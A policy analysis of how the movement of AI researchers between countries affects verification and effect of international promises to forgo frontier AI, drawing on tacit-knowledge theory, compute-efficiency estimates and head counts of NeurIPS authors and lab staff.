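# Researcher Mobility and National Promises to Forgo Frontier AI

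## What it means to forgo frontier AI, and how people carry know-how

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Most of that work happens in the United States and China. Some researchers think it is so dangerous that they want states to promise to stop it or never start. A state that made such a promise could count its chips and inspect its data centres. Its researchers would be harder to control, because they keep what they know when they change jobs, and many change countries. How much this movement matters depends on what goes into a frontier model and how much of that one person can take with them.

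### What goes into a frontier model

AI development is usually said to have three inputs: computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power, or compute, is the processing that a developer uses to train or run a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the total used in training strongly affects what the model can do. Data includes text, code, and automatically graded practice tasks, on which a model learns by trial and error. Algorithms are the methods: the design of the network, the training procedure, and many small tricks that get more capability from the same chips.

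Skilled people are a fourth input, and the others depend on them because people invent the algorithms and choose the data. Uppsala University (2026), presenting a policy memo on the choices of mid-sized economies, lists talent alongside compute, energy and data. The relevant group is small. Scher (2026) puts it at thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

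Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute would not pause progress, because better data and algorithms would keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve. Proposals for a halt therefore cover research as well as chips, and so affect researchers.

### What a promise would cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a proposal as a full draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use. It would also ban "restricted research", which is work that advances AI towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) or that would make violations harder to detect. People could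 keep using existing AI. Scher notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier research but could go on serving their existing models. A state that fully kept its promise would therefore still have many people doing permitted work that is similar to restricted research.

The case for a research ban is partly that many experiments need little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For around half of these innovations, the developers had used less computing capacity than eight H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. Inspectors who watched only chips would miss this work,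 so they would also need to watch the people capable of it.

An agreement might not bind every country. Scher and colleagues want every country to join, while Finke assumes a treaty between China and the members of NATO that leaves out some states with a much smaller but real capacity to build frontier AI. Negotiators could also agree to let a few states continue. In the last two cases, a restraint line separates *forgoing states*, which have promised not to develop frontier AI, from *continuing states*, which still develop it, either with permission or because they never joined. A forgoing state that resumes the work, openly or in secret, attempts a *breakout*.

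### Whether any state has promised

By early December 2026, no state had publicly promised to forgo frontier AI. Most states build none because they lack the chips, money or people, not because they have committed to forgo it.

Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 aimed at safeguards. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked for testing before release, common standards, and perhaps an international institution to set standards and enable verification. None of them offered to stop developing frontier AI or to stay out of it. The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military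 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though the two countries went on competing for the lead. A few days later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked a summit in Barbados for a global framework on AI risks within a year. His host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, took a position close to the opposite of forgoing AI. She wanted all countries to have the chance to develop and try out AI for themselves, and to decide how they use it, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

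Some legislators have gone further than their governments. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 British parliamentarians asked their prime minister in September to back a ban, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the slowdown commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others made the same month. Those commitments bind no state. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own treaty does not yet exist.

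### What fits in a researcher's head

A trained model consists of weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Frontier models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive but is far too much for anyone to memorize, so a person who wants the weights has to copy them. A company's full code also has to be copied, though an engineer who wrote one part of it may be able to write that part again. Chips have to be shipped as freight, and they need a building and a power supply where they will be used.

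Methods are easier for people to carry. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that let a developer get more capability from the same compute) are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. Such a secret may be just a few sentences about what to change and by how much.

Knowing what failed may be even more valuable. Practitioners whom Scher cites report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones, so a developer must use a lot of compute to learn which ideas work at scale. A researcher who saw those experiments already knows the results, so a state that cannot get many chips could use that knowledge to avoid repeating some of them.

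Researchers also carry judgement, such as a feel for when a training run is going wrong. Scholars call this kind of skill tacit knowledge because people learn it by doing and documents do not fully convey it. Researchers also know which former colleagues are good and which of those might follow them.

Large developers divide their work, so each employee sees only some of it. What they know also goes out of date. Scher expects that if developers kept their methods secret, outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier. An insider's advantage over the public would then last a matter of months, as long as the frontier kept moving. Under a worldwide halt, the secrets researchers held at the time would keep their value for much longer.

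Automation could matter more than any of this. Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at doing it. Much of the know-how would then be in a capable model's weights, and stealing those weights would matter more than recruiting researchers. In 2026, Scher judged that humans were still important to the process but that the balance would probably shift substantially within several years. Evidence about human mobility applies most directly to the period before that shift.

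### Five routes

The simplest route is for a researcher who studied or worked abroad to move back to their country of origin. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) suggests that mid-sized powers could "call home" leading researchers if they offered an inspiring enough project.

A researcher may instead take a job with a foreign firm. This need not involve a move, since the firm can open an office in the city where the researcher already lives. A researcher can also work remotely, advising a team abroad by video, perhaps alongside another job, without border officials noticing. A visiting post at a university or company laboratory lasts months, after which the researcher returns home, so visitors can carry knowledge both ways.

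The last route is theft on departure, when an employee copies files before leaving. It is the only route by which weights or whole code bases leave with the person. It is also the easiest of the five to prove, because copying files, unlike remembering what they contain, can leave traces in the employer's logs.

A researcher's "home" or "origin" can mean where they were born, where they studied, or which passport they hold, and these often differ. A woman born in Wuhan may take her first degree in Toronto and become a Canadian citizen. Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, depending on the person's citizenship and residence status. Studies of AI talent mostly record the country of the first degree instead, because CVs list degrees but seldom citizenship. A "China-educated researcher" in such data is therefore someone with a first degree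 from a Chinese university, who may or may not be a Chinese citizen.

Mixing these categories can inflate a number. The *Blueprint* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as people who "originate from or currently work in" countries outside the United States and China. That group includes both a German working in California, whom Germany might hope to call home, and someone from China working in Toronto, whose home country is China. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how many researchers would answer a call home, or from which country.

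### Into a forgoing state, or out of it

Suppose a citizen of a forgoing state spends five years at a laboratory in a continuing state and then returns. The forgoing state breaks no promise by letting them back in, but if it later attempts a breakout, it starts with someone who has recently done the work. How much time this saves depends on what else the state lacks. Finke, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site at twelve. Returnees cannot speed up construction, but they can shorten the trial and error of learning to train a frontier model, so they matter most to a state that already has chips or can get them quickly.

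Researchers can also carry knowledge out of a forgoing state. A research ban takes away the work they trained for. Scher guesses informally, and calls the guess speculative, that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Some of the idle researchers would turn to permitted work, but others could move to a continuing state, where their old work is still legal. That state would then advance faster than it otherwise would have, even if the forgoing state kept every clause of its promise. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, and that the next closest actor might catch up a couple of years into a joint US–Chinese halt without global enforcement. Experienced emigrants would tend to shorten both intervals.

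Researchers who leave a forgoing state help a continuing state most in the first months after the promise, because their knowledge starts to age when the work at home stops. But those who return from a continuing state bring current methods whenever they come back, even ten years later.

Emigration could also end the promise indirectly. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty, under narrow conditions, after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely trigger would be a non-member state gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members.

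### Breaking, weakening and verifying a promise

Whether researcher mobility breaks a state's promise depends on how the promise is worded. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require each party to prohibit and prevent restricted research. If an emigrant resumes such research abroad, the home state is in breach only if that duty covers its citizens abroad. Remote work is a clearer case, because the researcher does the restricted work inside the state that promised to forgo it.

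Whether mobility weakens the promise's effect depends on outcomes rather than compliance. A state forgoes frontier AI so that the world, or a rival, gets dangerous systems later or not at all. Emigration can defeat that purpose even if the state keeps its promise. A state might also break its promise by tolerating a few remote workers, yet barely change the pace of AI.

Scher's proposed verification methods include interviews with researchers, intelligence work on known experts, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Inspectors could track a small, settled population with some confidence. Mobility makes this harder, because an expert who drops out of sight may have joined a secret project or just taken a job abroad. But it can also help inspectors, because people who leave can talk about what they saw. Scher suggests that an offer of asylum covering a whistleblower's family might encourage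 them to do so.

There is no forgoing state to study, so the evidence is indirect. Theories of tacit knowledge give reasons to expect that people matter in spreading know-how. Head counts show where frontier researchers studied and where they work, but not what know-how they took with them, and career-tracking studies follow those who return. The history of nuclear weapons includes émigrés who built a bomb and governments that later tried to keep such experts in place, sometimes by violence. Records of export licensing, visa screening, employment contracts and exit controls show how law can affect movement in peacetime. Draft treaties contain the few clauses written with AI researchers in mind.

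## The theoretical case: how much know-how lives in people

Where engineers live matters more if they can't write down everything needed to build a technology, because a rival then can't work from the documents alone. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who named tacit knowledge, argued in the mid-twentieth century that they can't: "we can know more than we can tell". Acquisition Talk's *The reason bureaucratic planning doesn’t resolve weapons risk* (2021) gives the example of launching aircraft from a carrier, where nobody, even in the navy, can list in order every task required.

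The sociologist Harry Collins looked for the same thing in physics laboratories. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and looked easy to copy. Collins interviewed British physicists who were trying to build their own, and published the results in 1974. None had succeeded from written sources alone. All who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and even direct contact did not guarantee success, partly because builders did not always know which details mattered. For example, the length of certain electrical leads was critical, but some people with working lasers had not realized it.

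MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied this idea to the bomb, drawing on the historical record and weapon designers' recollections. They argued that, contrary to the common view, nuclear weapons can in a qualified sense be uninvented. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, a later programme would have to reinvent part of what the designers had known.

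Their summary in The Independent includes a story about how badly good physicists misjudged the problem. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, because designing the weapon would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

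The claim has limits because skill is only one of the things a weapons programme needs. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists physicists and chemists alongside enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, test sites and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex. Some cases also fit the theory poorly, such as the states that developed uranium centrifuges largely by themselves.

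The argument depends on four premises. Some of the necessary skill must be unwritten. People must acquire it mainly by working with someone who has it. It must fade when the work stops. And rediscovering it by trial and error must be slow or expensive, since otherwise a determined newcomer could manage without a teacher. If all four held for frontier AI, a state that had forgone it would find a breakout harder with every year its researchers spent on other things, and a single experienced returnee could undo much of that effect.

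### Which premises hold for AI

Collins's physicists failed because a circuit diagram can omit details such as the length of a lead. A training script, by contrast, has to specify every setting or use a default that anyone with the software can look up, so a second team with the same code, data and machines will get nearly the same model without meeting the first.

Small experiments are also quick. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would complete a training run of 10^19 FLOP in about an hour, so a newcomer can fail and try again many times at that scale.

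Yet people who run such experiments still describe the work as a craft. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found it nearly impossible to scale up a model trained with SGD, an older training algorithm, using more than 128 examples per step. Another 2025 study found that, with the right settings, SGD does almost as well on this kind of model as its successor, Adam, although researchers had long believed it was inherently worse. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, call the choice of settings "a fine art", and when they used the published GPT-3 recipe, training became unstable on one dataset. All of these models were tiny. A frontier run can occupy a data centre for months, so few people get to practise at that scale, and unwritten skill probably matters most there.

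The premise that skill fades is the weakest of the four. A laboratory that stops work still has its code, experiment logs and trained models, all of which will be usable years later on suitable machines. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let staff continue serving existing models, which would keep some of their skills in use. AI is therefore unlikely to be uninvented unless the files are lost too.

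Much of what a researcher knows is secret rather than tacit. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anything a company can redact from a document is explicit knowledge, so an employee could pass it on in a phone call, with no apprenticeship, and a spy could steal it without recruiting anyone. The nuclear analogy therefore overstates how much AI know-how is tied to particular people and understates how fast some of it can spread.

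### Cheap to invent, expensive to exploit

How much a recruit is worth also depends on how much hardware it takes to invent a new method and then to benefit from it. The main evidence on inventing is Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the source of Scher's figure that about half of the innovations in two large models needed less than eight H100s. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and added up the computation behind the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each one. The Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips of an older type. Nine of the 36 took hardly any computation because they only rearranged the same arithmetic to run more efficiently, though some of these needed many chips at once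 for a test.

If inventing new methods takes little hardware, the scarce input is people who can invent them, so researchers' mobility matters more. A state that had promised to forgo frontier AI but attracted a few dozen such people could keep improving its methods on clusters too small for inspectors to find. Barnett similarly concludes that US export controls on AI chips seem unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

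There are reasons to discount the finding. Barnett counted only published successes, which leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work that checked whether ideas held up in larger models. The count also leaves out the closed companies, which run the largest experiments. Hardware needs have also been growing about 2.1-fold a year, and on that trend the median innovation of 2028 would use around 1,000 H100s. However, Barnett expects that researchers who were short of chips would learn to use them more efficiently.

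The same catalogue shows how much know-how can spread without anyone moving. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 and could read about the other 12.

To measure how much compute such innovations save once someone has them, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with modern features removed and recorded how much more compute each needed to reach the same result. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The combined saving at small scale was less than a hundredfold, including published estimates for features they could not test. An earlier paper by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

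Gundlach and colleagues concluded that most of the difference comes from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. These were the move from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, to the Transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. At 2023 levels of compute, the early Transformer increased efficiency about 352-fold and the new rule about 3.7-fold. Together the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These figures are long extrapolations, since the largest Transformer trained for the comparison had 29 million parameters, but they fit what practitioners say about ideas working differently at scale.

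A state with few chips gets much less out of the best methods, however good its recruits are, which makes researcher mobility matter less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have produced gains by a factor of tens of thousands for developers at the frontier of compute, but have helped small developers only about as much as better hardware has. The two big algorithmic changes were also published years ago, so nobody needs to hire an insider to learn about them.

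The two findings do not conflict. The Transformer appears in both papers. Its inventors needed only one machine, but the developers who gained most from it were those who could later train it on thousands. An idea that will matter greatly in a large run may also look modest in a small one. An insider who remembers the large-scale results can spare a state the large-scale tests, but only a state with a great many chips could have run them.

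Patel and Han combined public model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. A researcher cannot memorize a text collection but can remember how a company filtered it. Patel and Han also think that efficiency understates what the model work achieved. In their view, that work mainly made very large amounts of compute usable, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. That knowledge, too, is most useful to a state with a large cluster.

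DeepSeek-V3 shows how far good methods can stretch a limited supply of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the model's 2.8 million chip-hours of training with the 30.8 million that Meta used, on better chips, for a version of Llama 3.1 that performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's number. Even if it is right, the training was equivalent to running about 1,900 data-centre chips for two months, far more than eight chips.

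### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, and that the leading companies' secrets are nine months ahead of published work. A state without those secrets would then need 3^0.75, or about 2.3, times as much compute to match a state that had all of them.

Recruits would bring only part of the advantage, because each has seen only part of the work and the data stays behind. These gains multiply, so half of a 2.3-fold advantage is the square root of 2.3. If the recruits together carry half, hiring them is equivalent to having about 1.5 times the compute.

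The threefold rate comes from the paper by Ho and colleagues, and newer estimates include both higher and lower rates. The most recent, from Patel and Han in September 2026, is 1.57 times a year. It covers only public recipes in small models and leaves out the later stages of training, which have driven much recent progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* covers all of training and gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. Its author admits that the guess might be different on another day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that several well-known estimates of three or four times a year agree only by accident, because they measure different things.

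Epoch AI's figure covers all of training, so it is the better replacement when a state is trying to reach the frontier. The table shows the result for each rate and how much of a hundredfold compute gap would remain after the recruits arrived.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth of all the secrets | Worth of the recruits | What remains of a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han) | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 84-fold |
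| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.3 times | 1.5 times | 66-fold |
| 10 times (Epoch AI, best guess) | 5.6 times | 2.4 times | 42-fold |
| 50 times (Epoch AI, top of range) | 18.8 times | 4.3 times | 23-fold |

In every row of the table, the recruits save the state four and a half of the nine months. A hundredfold gap in compute equals about four years of progress at the threefold annual rate, or two years at the tenfold rate, so a state that far behind cannot reach the frontier by recruiting. It would probably also gain less than the table shows, because the most valuable methods improve small training runs less than large ones.

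The result changes if the forgoing state has hidden chips. Suppose they supply half the compute that a frontier model needs. If recruits multiply the state's effective compute by 1.5, it can do as much as if it had three-quarters of the compute needed. If they multiply it by 2.4, it has more than enough. If the state could wait instead, a training run that would have taken a year on the hidden chips would take eight months with the lower multiplier or five with the higher one. On these assumptions, negotiators deciding how many undeclared chips to tolerate would have to divide the limit by about 1.5 to 2.4 for a state that can hire experienced people.

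The calculation leaves out tacit skill, which does not show up as an efficiency gain. If an inexperienced team ruins half of its large training runs, experienced recruits are worth another factor of two. This too helps only a state that can attempt large runs.

### If AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that people do the research, and they are doing less of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the company's own research its coding agents can do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

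METR sees the same trend in public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

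It is harder to establish whether this speeds up the making of new models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

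If AI agents come to do most of the research, a breakout will depend less on who returns home and more on which models and chips the state can use. The tacit-knowledge argument depends most on the premise that skill passes only between people who work together, which no longer holds when the skill is in a model file that anyone can copy. A state that has forgone frontier AI might even hold such a model legally, since the draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI. This is presumably why Scher's 28 verification mechanisms include some that would stop models capable of AI research from being built or spreading. Scher points out that AI researchers are trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect than human ones, although governments could monitor them closely with fewer legal and moral objections.

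The agents would still need chips, both to run on and for their experiments. Researchers still dispute how much this would limit them. If most gains come from methods that pay off only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a state with many artificial researchers and few chips would soon run short of useful work for them. Data may be an exception. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could find simply by testing.

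Automation might also, for a while, raise the value of what people know. If it doubled the pace of progress, the threefold yearly gain in the worked example would become ninefold. The same recruits, carrying half of the nine-month lead, would then be worth as much as having 2.3 times the compute, instead of 1.5 times.

A better argument for the lasting value of people is that agents are still weak at deciding what is worth doing. In one of METR's tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train their models largely on problems that a computer can mark. Something like the choice of a research direction is much harder to mark, because nobody may know for months whether it was good. Even within engineering, OpenAI's results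 are uneven. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and at 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

Scarce judgement becomes more valuable when labour is cheap. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in coding-agent costs. Someone who directs that much work and chooses the right experiments accomplishes far more than they could have alone a few years ago. They could do the same in another country that had the agents and the chips. If agents keep improving at the rate METR measures, human judgement may not stay this valuable for long. While it does, a forgoing state could gain more from a handful of research leaders than from hundreds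 of capable engineers, whose work agents are already taking over.

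## Head counts: who builds frontier AI and where they were educated

Nobody keeps a register of the people who build frontier AI, so estimates of their number start from the names on published papers. To gauge how many people inspectors might have to track, Scher and colleagues give three figures: hundreds of critical people, about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, and about 70,000 attendees at the top AI conferences.

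To reach 5,000, they started with the contributors named in the publications on six models. Google named 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, Meta 559 for Llama 3 and OpenAI 470 for GPT-5. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek named 199 for V3, Alibaba 177 for Qwen3 and Moonshot AI 168 for Kimi K2. The total is 2,708. Scher and colleagues rounded up generously because Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to be counted and other companies may also have capable staff. Almost half of the 5,000 is an allowance for people they could not count. The lists also include some people who know little about training models. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) counted 197 authors on the V3 report, 47 of whom worked only in data annotation, business or compliance.

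The figure of "hundreds" is less well supported. Scher and colleagues call it a common belief and cite one interview from 2025, in which David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI research laboratory, guessed that he would trust "sub-150" people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. That is one employer's opinion of whom he would hire, though it is consistent with how few people get to practise on the largest training runs.

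They show no calculation for the 70,000, but we can roughly check it using NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), the largest AI conference. According to The Economist, NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of more than 21,000 papers in 2025, and a sample of those papers had between six and seven authors each. That makes about 35,000 authors, or fewer after removing duplicates. A total of 70,000 across all the top conferences is plausible, but most of those people have probably never worked on a frontier model.

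### Conference authors

Most evidence on where researchers come from covers conference authors. The best-known count is the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank at the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo sampled 675 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2019 and recorded where each had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work. Its *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) describes them as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers. The conference accepted about that share of papers, but a paper acceptance rate doesn't show how the authors rank among all researchers. Mediocre researchers can co-author excellent papers, and some strong researchers work at secretive companies and may submit nothing.

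In that sample, 59 per cent of authors worked at US institutions. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 31 per cent of these US-based authors had first degrees from the United States, 27 per cent from China, and 11 per cent each from Europe and India. The group had only about 400 people, so the four-point gap between the US-educated and China-educated could easily be chance.

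MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise with NeurIPS 2022 and found that the China-educated share of all authors had risen from 29 to 47 per cent. At US institutions, the China-educated share had caught up with the US-educated share, at 38 and 37 per cent respectively, according to *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025) by ITIF, a US technology policy think tank.

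The Economist then applied the same method to 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. Half of the researchers had begun their careers in China, as City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* also reported. The table compares the three years, and its last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
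| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| China-educated, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| China-educated and at US institutions, among all authors | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| Growth in China's pool if all of these moved there | 145% | 57% | 30% |

The last row shows how much a mass return could matter. In 2020, when US politicians were proposing to restrict Chinese students' visas, MacroPolo calculated that China would more than double its number of top researchers if all those of Chinese origin in the United States had to leave and went home. By 2025 the same exodus would have added less than a third. The number who could move had risen because the conference had grown, but the number already working in China had risen much faster.

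A newer count, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026), shows the same trend in the years since ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent, while the US share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The 2022 figures differ slightly from the Tracker's, so the two series should not be joined.

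Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. The chart shows net flows, so part of the drop may reflect more people leaving. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country.

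These counts probably overstate China's share of the people who build frontier models. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. The American lead was also larger among the most elite authors. ITIF reports that 57 per cent of the top 2 per cent or so worked in the United States in 2022, compared with 42 per cent of the whole sample.

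The counts also don't show nationality. MacroPolo describes 42 per cent of the 2022 authors as "foreign nationals" working in a different country, but it checked only where they took their first degrees. Many of those educated in China have since become US citizens or permanent residents, so a rule based on nationality would probably affect fewer than the 38 per cent of authors at US institutions who studied in China.

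Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a broader definition. Its *Voices of Innovation* found that 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. CSET listed the 100 US-based researchers with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines the two. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. CSET searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for signs of a foreign background. Fifty of the 217 came from China and 14 from India.

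CSET's 70 per cent is based on where people worked in September 2022, before ChatGPT. About 74 per cent of them had been mainly at universities while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired. The figure therefore does not describe the staff of AI companies, though people often cite it as if it did. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), for example, uses it in an argument about foreign employees at frontier laboratories and dates it to July 2023. The definition of "foreign-educated" is also very wide, since it would include an American with a master's degree from Oxford. But CSET left out anyone whose background was unclear, so it may have missed some immigrants.

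Just Security also cites MacroPolo figures for NeurIPS 2024, but these are best ignored. They appear on a website that uses MacroPolo's name, in an article dated June 2020, more than four years before the conference.

### Inside the companies

AI laboratories do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so the evidence comes from leaks, credits and visa records. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's new "superintelligence" laboratory in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. All 11 were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to a memo described by Metz and Tan in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. This small group of star recruits may not resemble the rest of the industry. But if only a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI, recruits like these are probably among them.

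The conference data seem to overstate the share of OpenAI staff who studied in China. The Economist checked 483 people credited on GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, less than half the China-educated share among NeurIPS authors at US institutions. The credits include marketing, design and leadership staff, which lowers the figure. But even if a third of those credited did no research and none of that third had a Chinese degree, the share among the rest would be about 22 per cent.

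Records of H-1B visas, which let American employers hire foreign workers temporarily for specialized jobs, add little. Metz and Tan report that Meta received about 6,300 approvals in 2025, more than any company except Amazon, but these cover the whole firm. Anthropic had only 219 beneficiaries approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. The totals do not show who trains models or which passports they hold, and they leave out permanent residents, naturalized citizens and people on other visas. Anthropic evidently thinks it depends on foreign staff to some extent, because it warned investors that changes in immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled people.

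These partial figures allow a rough estimate of how many people could carry frontier know-how from American companies to China. The Google, Meta and OpenAI lists that Scher and colleagues used contain 2,164 names. If 15 per cent of these people studied in China, as at OpenAI, the total is about 325. If the share is 35 per cent, as among conference authors at US institutions in 2025, the total is about 760. The lists from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot contain 544 names, so if those 325 to 760 people all moved to these three companies, the companies' credited staff would grow by between 60 and 140 per cent.

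That is far more than the 30 per cent for conference authors, because American companies employ a larger share of the people who build frontier models than of the people who publish papers. The estimate is crude, because it leaves out Anthropic, xAI and several large Chinese developers, and because some of Google's staff work outside the United States. It is also an upper limit, since most of the China-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed up from the 2019 sample had stayed in the United States. Still, it suggests that several hundred people could bring current methods home if China alone promised to forgo frontier AI, or leave for China if the United States alone did.

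### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

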